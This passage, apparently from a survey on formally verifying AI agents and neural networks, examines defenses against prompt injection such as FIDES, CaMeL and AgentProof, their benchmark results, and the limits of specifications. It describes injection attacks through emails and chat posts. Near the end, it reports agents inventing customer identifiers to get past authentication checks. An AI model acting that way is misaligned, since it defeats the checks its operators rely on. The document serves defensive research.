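A language model produces text, which has no effect on the world until another program acts on it. In an agent, that program is the agent loop. It sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool requested in the reply, adds the tool's result to the conversation and calls the model again. Because the loop is ordinary software, a verifier can assume that the model may write anything and, without analyzing the model, try to prove that the loop never carries out a forbidden action.

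Treating a language model as unknown is the coarsest sound abstraction of it. As the last section showed, this is also the tightest sound abstraction for a model that samples from its full distribution. The certificate can be produced without access to the weights, and it stays valid if the developer switches to another model or an attacker fully controls the model's output.

Suppose an agent pays invoices, and its loop makes a payment only if the recipient is on a fixed list of suppliers and the day's total stays at or below 1,000 euros. No reply from the model can push the total past this limit, so "at most 1,000 euros paid today" is an inductive invariant that holds for a run of any length. Because the model is treated as unknown, the developer must also consider implausible replies. A payment of minus 500 euros, for example, would lower the recorded total and allow an extra 500 euros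 of payments, so the loop has to reject negative amounts for the proof to work. The guarantee is still modest, because the agent could pay the wrong supplier 1,000 euros every day.

Fixed limits don't work when the same action is right in one situation and wrong in another. For example, an email assistant should forward a contract when the user asks, but not when a stranger's email tells it to. The stranger's email is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in data the agent will process. Both requests can produce the same tool call, so the loop has to track where the request came from.

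### Labels and their join

Information-flow control labels every piece of data and uses those labels to determine the label of anything computed from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies this method to agents, using an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read the data.

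When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. Combining trusted and untrusted data therefore gives untrusted data. The join of two reader lists is their intersection, so if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

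Any word in the conversation might influence any word of a language model's reply, so the loop gives the reply the join of all the labels in the conversation. A less restrictive label would require a proof that a particular message had no influence, and nobody can yet bound attention across a whole deployed model.

Suppose a user writes, "Read my newest email, then tell Maria I'm running ten minutes late." The policy lets the agent send an email only if the call is trusted and every recipient is allowed to read the data the call depends on.

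| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | trusted | anyone |
| The newest email, from a stranger | untrusted | user, stranger |
| The conversation after the agent reads it | untrusted | user, stranger |
| The model's message to Maria | untrusted | user, stranger |

The loop blocks the message because the message is untrusted and Maria isn't a permitted reader. Yet the message is harmless and is what the user asked for. The labels would be the same if the stranger's email had contained an instruction to write to Maria, so the policy can't distinguish the two cases.

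In the earlier sections, a loose bound led to an unknown verdict. An agent loop has to decide immediately, so here the loss of precision makes it refuse a task. The refusal also depends on the order of the steps. If the agent had written to Maria first and opened the email afterward, the loop would have allowed both.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which loses less precision because it keeps untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the loop fills in the contents when it makes the call. In the example, the stranger's email stays in a variable, so the conversation stays trusted and Maria gets her message.

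Some tasks, such as writing a summary, require a model to read the untrusted text. FIDES sends the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable. An injected instruction can still corrupt the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call.

In other tasks, the main model must learn something before it can choose its next step. For example, it may need to create a calendar event only if a recent email asks for a meeting. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no, and a policy can then let the main model act on that answer. The email's sender can still influence whether the agent creates an event, but can't pass an instruction to the main model through a yes or no. The sender's influence grows with the number of answers, since ten of them can distinguish 1,024 cases.

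The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes variables as a way to reduce "over-tainting" while keeping a deterministic guarantee. Some other systems use a language model to judge whether an information flow is safe, which brings back the component the abstraction was meant to leave out.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets, any sequence of tool calls that the loop allows must have the same effect on public data in both cases, so the agent can't copy a secret into a public place. The choice of calls can still reveal information about secrets. If an agent cancels a public event only when a confidential file mentions layoffs, anyone who sees the cancellation can infer that the file mentions them. Preventing this would essentially require banning every publicly visible action after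 the agent has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their model also leaves out timing and other side channels.

The proof assumes that each tool labels its results correctly and that the developer knows everything each tool reads and changes. It also treats the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as trusted. If a tool labels the contents of a public web form as trusted, the proof will still be formally correct, but the loop will follow instructions that a stranger typed into the form.

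Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. They labeled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This works well for an experiment, but a company deploying an agent can't label data this way because it doesn't know in advance which attacks it will face.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The basic agent puts every tool result straight into the conversation. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

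| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic agent, policy enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policy enforced, none succeeded against either, so the variables help by letting the agent complete more tasks. Under the policy, FIDES completed eight percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, but 34 points fewer than the basic agent completed with no protection.

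About 24 of those 34 points disappear before the policy refuses anything, largely because GPT-4o often mishandles the variables. Better models should reduce this loss. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, completed 68 percent of the travel tasks under the policy, compared with GPT-4o's 41 percent.

The refusals are harder to avoid because the right actions in 20 of the 97 tasks depend on what the data contains. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do.

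The count of zero successful attacks also needs qualifying, because AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the policy on, and Costa and colleagues reclassified them after manual inspection. Across all the systems, the reclassified cases included calls that the loop had blocked, but also actions that the policy permits, such as posting a Slack message without a link. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, and an attacker can still do whatever the policy allows.

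### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, sets the agent's steps before any untrusted data arrives. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

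For example, the privileged model might write this plan:

1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's email address.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the program is written before the interpreter reads the messages. But the attacker can post a false address for Bob, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient denies step 3 even when the address is really Bob's.

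The case for CaMeL's security rests on its design, not a formal proof. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers listed this lack of formality as a limitation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make static analysis difficult and hinder strong guarantees. The design also assumes that the interpreter is correct, that tool outputs are labeled correctly, and that the user's prompt and the outputs of some tools are trustworthy.

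According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later re-runs support the claim about attacks much better than the claim about tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In *Kairos* (2026), an average of 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded in one configuration, and CaMeL completed about 40 percent of the tasks.

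Both of those papers introduce rival systems, and *SecureClaw* tested CaMeL through an adapter, so their figures might understate what CaMeL can do. Nikolaou and colleagues had less reason to make CaMeL look bad, since their system extends it. In their tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks and refused 26. In the other 22, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted.

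*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal model of information flow in agents, reports results that separate the effect of CaMeL's policies from that of its architecture. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on and roughly twice as many with them off, so enforcing the policies prevented it from completing around half of the tasks it could otherwise do. The paper's own agent, Randori, completed about as many with its checks on as CaMeL did with its policies off.

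*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Those improvements should help with the 22 failed plans, but a better plan can't always avoid a refusal. The score of TypeGuard, a similar system, fell from 15 to 8 out of 21 on the Slack tasks once it enforced its policies. Its developers observe that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit."

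One remedy is endorsement, in which a person or program declares an untrusted value trusted. For instance, the user might confirm that Bob's address is correct. In the experiments with Randori, endorsement recovered the refused tasks but reduced security somewhat. Each endorsement adds an assumption that the proof does not check. Costa and colleagues also warn that people grow tired of confirming requests when there are too many.

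### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so it may block the last step of a plan after carrying out all the others. Checking calls one at a time also leaves it with no natural way to express a rule about the whole run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the complete plan before any of it runs.

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states with transitions between them. It ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so either branch may run and a loop may repeat any number of times. If it can't determine in advance whether a value is trustworthy, it treats the value as untrusted. The states and transitions cover every order in which the plan's steps can run and perhaps some impossible ones. A model checker then searches all the paths through them for violations of the rules.

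One rule for a team that responds to cyberattacks is that the agent must not disconnect a computer from the network without human approval. If any path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans. CaMeLoT caught all of them, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what kind of rule CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often plans break such rules.

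An accepted plan still needs CaMeL's checks while it runs. CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo, because the rest depend on facts such as who has access to a shared file when the plan runs.

### AgentProof and fixed workflows

Many developers limit how freely a model can plan by defining the agent's workflow as a graph, in which each node is a step (such as a model call, a tool call or a human review) and each edge is a permitted transition. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these graphs from four popular agent frameworks and checks them before deployment.

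Suppose a customer service agent classifies each complaint and sends it either to a human reviewer or to an automatic reply, and both routes lead to a refund. To check that a human reviews every case before a refund, AgentProof deletes the human node and searches the graph from the start. The search still reaches the refund through the automatic reply, so AgentProof reports that path. If the developer removes the edge from the automatic reply to the refund, the search no longer reaches the refund. This proves that no path through the graph leads to a refund without a review, whatever the model writes when it classifies a complaint.

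The analysis treats every edge as one the agent might take, even if the model would never choose it. It is therefore sound for the graph but can raise false alarms. Structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes take about a tenth of a second.

The proof applies to the graph that AgentProof extracts, so the extraction must be correct. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, AgentProof identifies a human review by looking for "human" in the node's name. It would miss a reviewer node named "manager_approval" and raise a false alarm. It would also count a model call named "humanize_reply" as a human review, which could produce a false proof. Xavier and colleagues plan to use the framework's own markers for human input instead.

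Some of the rules are also weaker than they look. AgentProof's standard check for human oversight requires only a human node somewhere in the graph, and the path-by-path check in the refund example is optional. One sample policy requires approval for software deployments, but AgentProof reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before the approval. So a workflow that deploys once and ends without approval would pass.

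Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 small workflows that they wrote themselves. Five had structural defects, such as an email agent that drafts a reply but has no edge leading to the "send" step, and ten had no human node. They included defects on purpose, so these numbers don't measure how common such problems are in real agents.

### The limits of static analysis and blocking

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in agents. It concludes that static analysis works only for finite workflows that the developer fixes in advance, whereas most deployed agents choose their steps as they go. The verified systems in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, but a long programming task may take hundreds. None of the approaches reviewed is at once sound, complete and scalable.

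FIDES and CaMeL don't need a fixed workflow because they check calls during the run. The guarantee applies to the loop, which is the same program for every task, and covers plans that nobody foresaw. But it only rules out forbidden calls, and an agent that can't make a call may fail at its task or try something else. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They give this finding their lowest certainty rating.

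### Cheaper proofs about the agent's software

Everything so far assumes that the loop's own code is correct. Proving that used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

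The proven properties are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points that the libraries' developers use for automated testing. They show that the program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

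This kind of proof could help certify the software around an agent's model, including the loop, the interpreter, the label tracking, the policy checks and the code of the tools. If the certificate assumes that the model may write anything, it only has to cover this software. For example, a memory error in the program that reads the model's replies could let a carefully written reply bypass the policy check. Claude's proofs rule out errors of that type in the libraries they cover.

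Freedom from crashes isn't enough, though, since an interpreter can run without crashing and still attach the wrong labels. Certifying the agent requires proving that every tool call the loop makes has passed the policy check, and that the labels in that check include every source that could have influenced the call. This property depends on what the code computes, so someone has to formulate it for each design before Claude or anyone else can prove it. The proof would still assume that the labels the tools assign are correct, and no analysis of the code can establish that a sender whose address is marked as trusted deserves that trust.

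## Writing down what counts as harm

An agent loop can enforce only rules that somebody has written down, and a network verifier checks only the property it is given. The argument in the first section holds only if the unsafe set contains everything harmful. No verifier can check that condition, because doing so would mean comparing a formula with what people care about.

As before, U is the set of traces that the specification forbids, and H is the set of harmful ones. If U omits part of H, a certified agent can still cause harm. Including harmless traces in U doesn't invalidate a proof of no harm, but a good agent may then fail verification or have to refuse useful work.

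### From flight rules to fraud

Some of the easiest specifications to write concern ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each possible piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. In *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, Goubault and Putot give the example of a rule that the network must advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.

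This rule is precise, but it doesn't cover an intruder at 50,000 feet. It also covers only one network output at a time, so it can't rule out the closed-loop collisions that Bak and Tran found. It forbids needless turns that far from the intruder, though these are usually just a nuisance. If a third aircraft made the turn sensible, the rule would still forbid it, because the network has no input for a third aircraft.

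A minimum distance between cars looks just as simple. Suppose the rule is that a self-driving car must stay at least 10 m behind the car in front. At 100 km/h the car covers 10 m in 0.36 seconds, so the rule permits very dangerous driving. In a traffic jam, it forbids ordinary driving. A better rule makes the distance depend on speed. If the car behind travels at speed v, reacts after r seconds and brakes at rate b, while the car in front travels at speed u and brakes at rate B, the gap must be at least

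vr + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

With a reaction time of one second and braking rates of 6 and 8 m/s², the required gap is 44 m when both cars drive at 100 km/h and 1.4 m when both drive at 5 km/h. The formula still forbids too much, because it counts a violation even when another driver causes it by cutting in. The engineer could instead require the self-driving car to brake whenever the gap is too small, but that rule allows a collision if the other driver cuts in too close.

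Perception is harder to specify. Goubault and Putot ask how anyone would define mathematically that a network must recognize a stop sign. No formula picks out the pictures that show one. The usual substitute is to require the network to give the same label to every picture in a small ball around a chosen picture x\*, meaning every picture whose pixels all lie within ε of the pixels of x\*. This assumes that small enough changes to x\* don't alter what it shows.

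The ball around x\* omits most pictures that mean the same thing as x\*. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left can turn a black pixel at an edge white, which is the largest change a pixel can undergo, so the shifted picture may lie far outside the ball. If the network mislabels x\* itself, a certificate proves only that it makes the same mistake on all the neighbors. With a large ball, the specification also rules out correct answers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, every ball contains the same uniform gray picture, so a classifier can meet the specification for all pictures only by giving them all the same label. Verifiers usually certify much smaller balls, such as those with ε = 2/255, and for these the omissions are the bigger problem.

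The rule "no private data in the output" concerns what a text reveals, but the judge in the BEAVER experiments looked for known email addresses. Such a judge misses an address with "at" written out as a word, or a description that identifies somebody without naming them. It would also reject a reply that gives users their own address.

Checking for forbidden strings also can't determine where information came from. Suppose an assistant with access to personnel files tells a visitor that Ben's birthday is May 4. That sentence leaks a secret if the assistant took the date from the files, but not if it took the date from Ben's public web page. Defining a leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret, as in the explicit secrecy that Costa and colleagues proved for FIDES. Computer scientists call such a condition a hyperproperty, and in general no set of forbidden single traces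 can express it.

"Does not help a fraud" is even harder to write down, because a fraudster can use a polite payment reminder, an explanation of how banks check a caller's identity, or a spreadsheet formula. A rule against messages that ask for bank details would miss the payment reminder if the fraudster adds the account number later. It would also block an employer from asking new employees for the bank details it needs to pay them.

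### Two identical traces

Suppose a company's agent receives an email from the accountant's address asking for the customer list, and sends the list. The run is harmful if a thief who stole the accountant's password wrote the email, but not if the accountant wrote it. If the trace records only messages and tool calls, it is identical in both cases.

Any specification over these traces gives both runs the same verdict, because the fact that separates the two cases isn't in the trace. It must either permit the theft or block the accountant, and writing the formula more carefully can't avoid this.

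An engineer can add a variable for who wrote the email, so that the specification forbids exactly the harmful run. But the agent can't see that variable, so it has to act the same way on both days. If the environment model allows stolen passwords, the verifier will find the forbidden run for any agent that sends the list when asked by email. The only agent that passes is one that never does, even when the request really comes from the accountant.

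Evidence helps if the agent can observe it. If the agent must receive a confirmation from the accountant's phone before sending the list, a thief who has only her password produces a different trace from hers, but a thief who also has her phone does not.

### Balls around sentences

A small ball around an image contains other images, but a sentence has no such neighbors because changing even one word gives a different sentence. Verifiers for text therefore often put the ball around the vectors that represent the words.

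The balls that verifiers can handle are tiny. Zhang and colleagues, who certified the behavior of attention heads in BERT-tiny and GPT-2, report that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest token swap. To turn the original sentence into another of the same length, at least one vector would have to move all the way to a different token, so the original is the only real text in the ball. No typed text produces the other points in it.

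Such a certificate can still show that an attention pattern doesn't depend on a fragile numerical coincidence. But it covers almost nothing as a specification of how a model should treat texts that mean the same thing, and the only point in the certified region that an attacker can reach by typing is its center, the original input.

A bigger ball would not simply fix this. In BERT-tiny, the larger radius would have to grow 15-fold to reach even the closest pair of words. Words with nearby vectors can also differ in meaning. For example, "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so training can place them close together. If a ball around a film review contains both, a sentiment classifier must give praise and criticism the same label to meet the specification.

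The alternative is to build the set from changes that preserve meaning, such as synonyms or paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny with three sets of five paraphrases, certifying the shape that each set spans. With the ball of radius 0.002, two first-layer heads both got perfect results. The paraphrase sets were much harder to certify, but they showed a difference between the heads. One head kept the same most-attended token in 43 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the set, and the other in 0 to 57 percent.

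The shape matters as well as the examples. "Not bad" and "quite good" mean roughly the same. The smallest box that contains both pairs of vectors also contains "not good" and "quite bad", because a box lets each position vary separately. The straight line between the two phrases excludes these opposites, but only its endpoints are text that anyone would write. Neither shape includes "rather nice", so a certificate for either would leave out other paraphrases.

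### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Most verifiers take specifications in VNN-LIB, the shared format of the yearly verification competition. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the property. For a ball around a picture, the query sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and requires that some wrong class score at least as high as the right one. If the verifier shows that no input fits this description, it has proved the property.

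Version 1.0 allowed one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, people had to merge two copies of the network into a single file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. In *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), Roy, Antony and colleagues present a version in which a query can declare several networks, or the same network several times. It can now state conditions on pairs of runs directly:

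- **Monotonicity:** if two loan applications differ only in income, the one with the higher income never gets the lower score.
- **Fairness:** if two applications differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, they get the same decision.
- **Global robustness:** any two inputs that are close together get similar outputs, wherever they lie.
- **Equivalence:** a compressed or retrained network gives nearly the same outputs as the original.

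These properties don't need a hand-labeled example at the center of a ball, but they have gaps too. The fairness rule allows a network to reject people by postcode, even if the postcode reveals their ethnicity. Global robustness has to refer to scores instead of labels, because the label has to change somewhere on any smooth path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog. A rule against all label changes would therefore forbid every useful classifier.

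Queries can also refer to a network's hidden values, so they can state properties of attention. The new version has a precise grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means, which Roy and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Agda. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the regular track came with a 2.0 version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of them and fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they didn't support.

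Even a purely numerical specification leaves choices open. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed one, and both could count as correct. The 2026 competition required a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly.

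A VNN-LIB 2.0 query is still a set of arithmetic constraints on a network's inputs, outputs and internal values. It can compare how the network treats two loan applications, but somebody has to supply the formula that defines unfair treatment.

### Letting a language model write the formula

The people who know what an agent must not do often can't write formal logic. A language model could translate for them, but Dantas and colleagues report discouraging accuracy ranges in their survey, with 24.8 to 34.2 percent for planning descriptions and 44.4 to 86.11 percent for temporal logic.

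The planning figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a model translates a description of a task into PDDL, a language used to tell planning software which objects exist, how they are arranged and what the goal is. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 percent were valid PDDL and planning software could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent described the right task. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 percent.

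Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can state rules about the order of events. For *nl2spec* (2023), five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a model to translate. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, correctly translated 16 of them, or 44.4 percent, into temporal logic. After people corrected parts of the translations, the total rose to 31, or 86.11 percent.

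At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. One reads, "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b holds either immediately or one step later, but the tool required b to hold exactly two steps later.

Dantas and colleagues warn against comparing the two ranges because the tests and scoring differ. They give the planning figures their lowest certainty rating because a single benchmark supports them, and its three domains are toy problems such as stacking blocks. Neither test used safety rules for agents, and the models are old.

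Newer models do much better on some tasks. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals written by video game testers, and each got more than 92 percent right. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested models on 15 requirements from real software documents. On the first try, GPT 5.2 was right 83 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 75 percent. The best models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

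Some of the remaining errors are more serious than the average scores indicate, because they make a specification forbid too little. Newcomb and Ochoa's six models did worst on the requirement that an operator may override an automatic mode except under two special conditions, getting it right on 17 percent of attempts. A typical wrong answer was "always, if the automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, then override is permitted next". When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whatever the system does. A verifier could therefore return "proved" for a system that permits the override in the situations where the requirement prohibits it.

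Other work finds similar trouble with small words and context. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 aerospace requirements and found that models identify the individual facts well but connect them wrongly, for example by reading "unless" as a plain "not". A formula's symbols also have to refer to the right things in the world. When *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) included that step in its test, the best of three systems got 46 percent of warehouse instructions and 60 percent of traffic-light instructions right.

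Software can check that a formula is well formed, but passing that check is poor evidence that the formula means what was intended. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose output was grammatical 93.7 percent of the time but equivalent to the intended formula only 27.8 percent of the time. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, added a planner, a plan checker and a language model as critic. Some planning tasks passed every check and still differed from the reference version in their starting state or goal, and the same pattern appeared with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. These differences aren't always errors, because a task can have more than one correct encoding.

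Dantas and colleagues point out that checking a translation in a new domain is circular. Unlike a benchmark, a new domain doesn't come with correct answers, so the check requires a correct formal description of the domain, which is what the translation was supposed to provide.

One of their suggestions, which eases the problem, is to generate two translations and have a model checker search for a trace that one permits and the other forbids. For the override rule, it might return a run in which a special condition is active and the operator overrides the system anyway. An engineer who can't read temporal logic can still say whether that run is acceptable. However, the method misses errors that both translations share, and Newcomb and Ochoa saw several models make the same mistake with the override rule.

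### The argument that nobody can specify harm

Better translation doesn't help if no correct formula exists. A general argument for that pessimistic view runs as follows:

1. A certificate covers only the harm that its specification describes.
2. Whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that the agent can't observe, such as what the recipient intends.
3. For an agent with open-ended tasks, no specification that people can write covers all such harm without also forbidding most useful work.
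4. So every certificate for a useful open-ended agent leaves some harm uncovered.

The first premise is true by definition, and the two customer-list emails support the second but don't establish the third. The emails rule out a specification that matches harm exactly, but a certificate only requires one that includes all harm. The argument therefore depends on how much useful work such a specification would forbid. It would forbid almost none for a cart on a track, but nobody has produced a good candidate for a general assistant.

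Current practice gives the third premise some support. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses principles written in ordinary language to state what a model should do. Dantas and colleagues count 58 principles in its constitution and note that two of them may conflict, and that nobody can prove the model complies with any of them, because they have no formal meaning. But developers may write in prose because it is convenient, so their choice doesn't show that a formal version is impossible.

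One response is to forbid a larger set of actions that is easy to define. For example, a company can forbid the agent to send any file outside the building, so it doesn't have to define which files would help a thief. This applies over-approximation to the specification itself, and it works well when a harm requires a particular capability, since removing an agent's ability to make payments prevents it from overpaying anyone. But forbidding more actions also blocks useful work. FIDES already completed fewer tasks under a policy that covered only a few kinds of harm. The larger set also has to contain the harm in question, which nobody can prove formally without a formal definition of that harm. Under the company's rule, the agent could still send a file that helps a thief to a dishonest employee inside the building. If an agent writes text for strangers, a set that surely contains everything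 useful to a fraudster may contain every letter the agent could write.

Engineers can prove that a system meets certain necessary conditions for safety, which is a weaker claim than that it does no harm. For example, a safe flight controller must not divide by zero, and a safe purchasing agent must not exceed its budget. Astrée proved conditions of this kind for Airbus. Engineers can keep adding conditions, each with its own proof.

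But an agent that pursues a goal may find gaps in a list of necessary conditions, so such a list is safest where the agent has no reason to look for them. In the study of blocked actions that Dantas and colleagues cite, customer service agents made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication checks when their direct route was closed. The survey compares seven systems for verifying or restricting agents, and none of them fully checks whether an identifier is genuine.

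The last approach is to learn the specification. People label traces as harmful or harmless, and developers train a classifier to predict the labels and measure how often it misses harm. VNN-LIB 2.0 can combine the policy and this classifier in one query that searches for an input where the classifier labels the policy's output as harmful. A proof would show that no such input exists, so its value depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

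Developers can bound that error statistically. If the judge catches all of 300 harmful traces drawn at random, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses at most about 1 percent of such traces. The bound depends on people having labeled the data correctly, and like the earlier statistical certificates, it doesn't cover cases that an attacker chooses. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if each harmful attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past the judge, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is above 99.99 percent. Training the agent against the judge has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever harmful behavior the judge fails to recognize.

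## Modeling the environment the agent acts in

A certificate for a closed loop applies only while the real environment behaves in ways the environment model allows (the fourth premise in the first section). An engineer can make this more likely by having the model allow more behaviors, but the verifier must then rule out harm under all of them.

### Widening the model

Environment models represent uncertainty through nondeterminism, meaning that the same state and action can lead to several next states. In the standard definition that Manganaris and colleagues give, the model contains a set of permitted transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and a next state. These transitions have no probabilities, so a proof has to cover even very unlikely ones. For physical systems, engineers usually express nondeterminism as a disturbance that can take any value up to some bound.

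For the improved cart from the section on closed loops, a wider bound on slip gives a weaker guarantee. At each step the cart halves its distance to a mark 1 m from the wall, and then slips by up to s meters, so it can never get closer to the wall than 1 − 2s meters. If s is 10 cm, the guaranteed clearance is 80 cm. An engineer who is unsure about the floor can raise the bound to 40 cm and still get a proof, but the guaranteed clearance shrinks to 20 cm. Above 50 cm no proof is possible, because the cart can hit the wall.

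A camera is much harder to model than slip, which is a single measurable number. No equation gives the images a camera can take from a given position, because light, weather and skid marks all change the picture. Several research groups have worked on the same example, an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centerline and which way it is heading, and a simple controller steers accordingly. Two short equations describe the aircraft's motion, but the step from its true position to the network's estimate is difficult to model.

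### A network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains an image generator against a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones, which makes the generated images more realistic. This generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a centerline dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs, which an ordinary verifier can handle.

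The training data consisted of 10,000 flight simulator images from one 200-meter stretch of runway. According to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Katz and colleagues made the verification tractable with two simplifications. They shrank the images from 200 × 360 pixels in color to 8 × 16 in grayscale, and they replaced the first generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

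They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a version of DeepZ to bound the steering command in each. The aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably straight heading. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centerline within 16 seconds and remains there.

These results hold for every image that the generator can produce. Applying them to a real aircraft requires assuming that the generator can produce every image the camera might take, which is false. Katz and colleagues write that it is unlikely to reproduce even its training images exactly, so they measured how far each training image is from the nearest image it can produce. Small distances are encouraging, but the generator learned from these images, and the proof doesn't cover images that are merely close to generated ones.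 Covering them would require a further proof that the controller tolerates small pixel changes around every generated image. Katz and colleagues leave that to future work, along with other weather and times of day.

The GAN's two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a given range of them covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace these numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, so that a certificate covers a stated range of conditions. Their generators are also more accurate. One with 50,000 parameters did better on runway images outside its training data than Katz and colleagues' original generator, which has 2.76 million.

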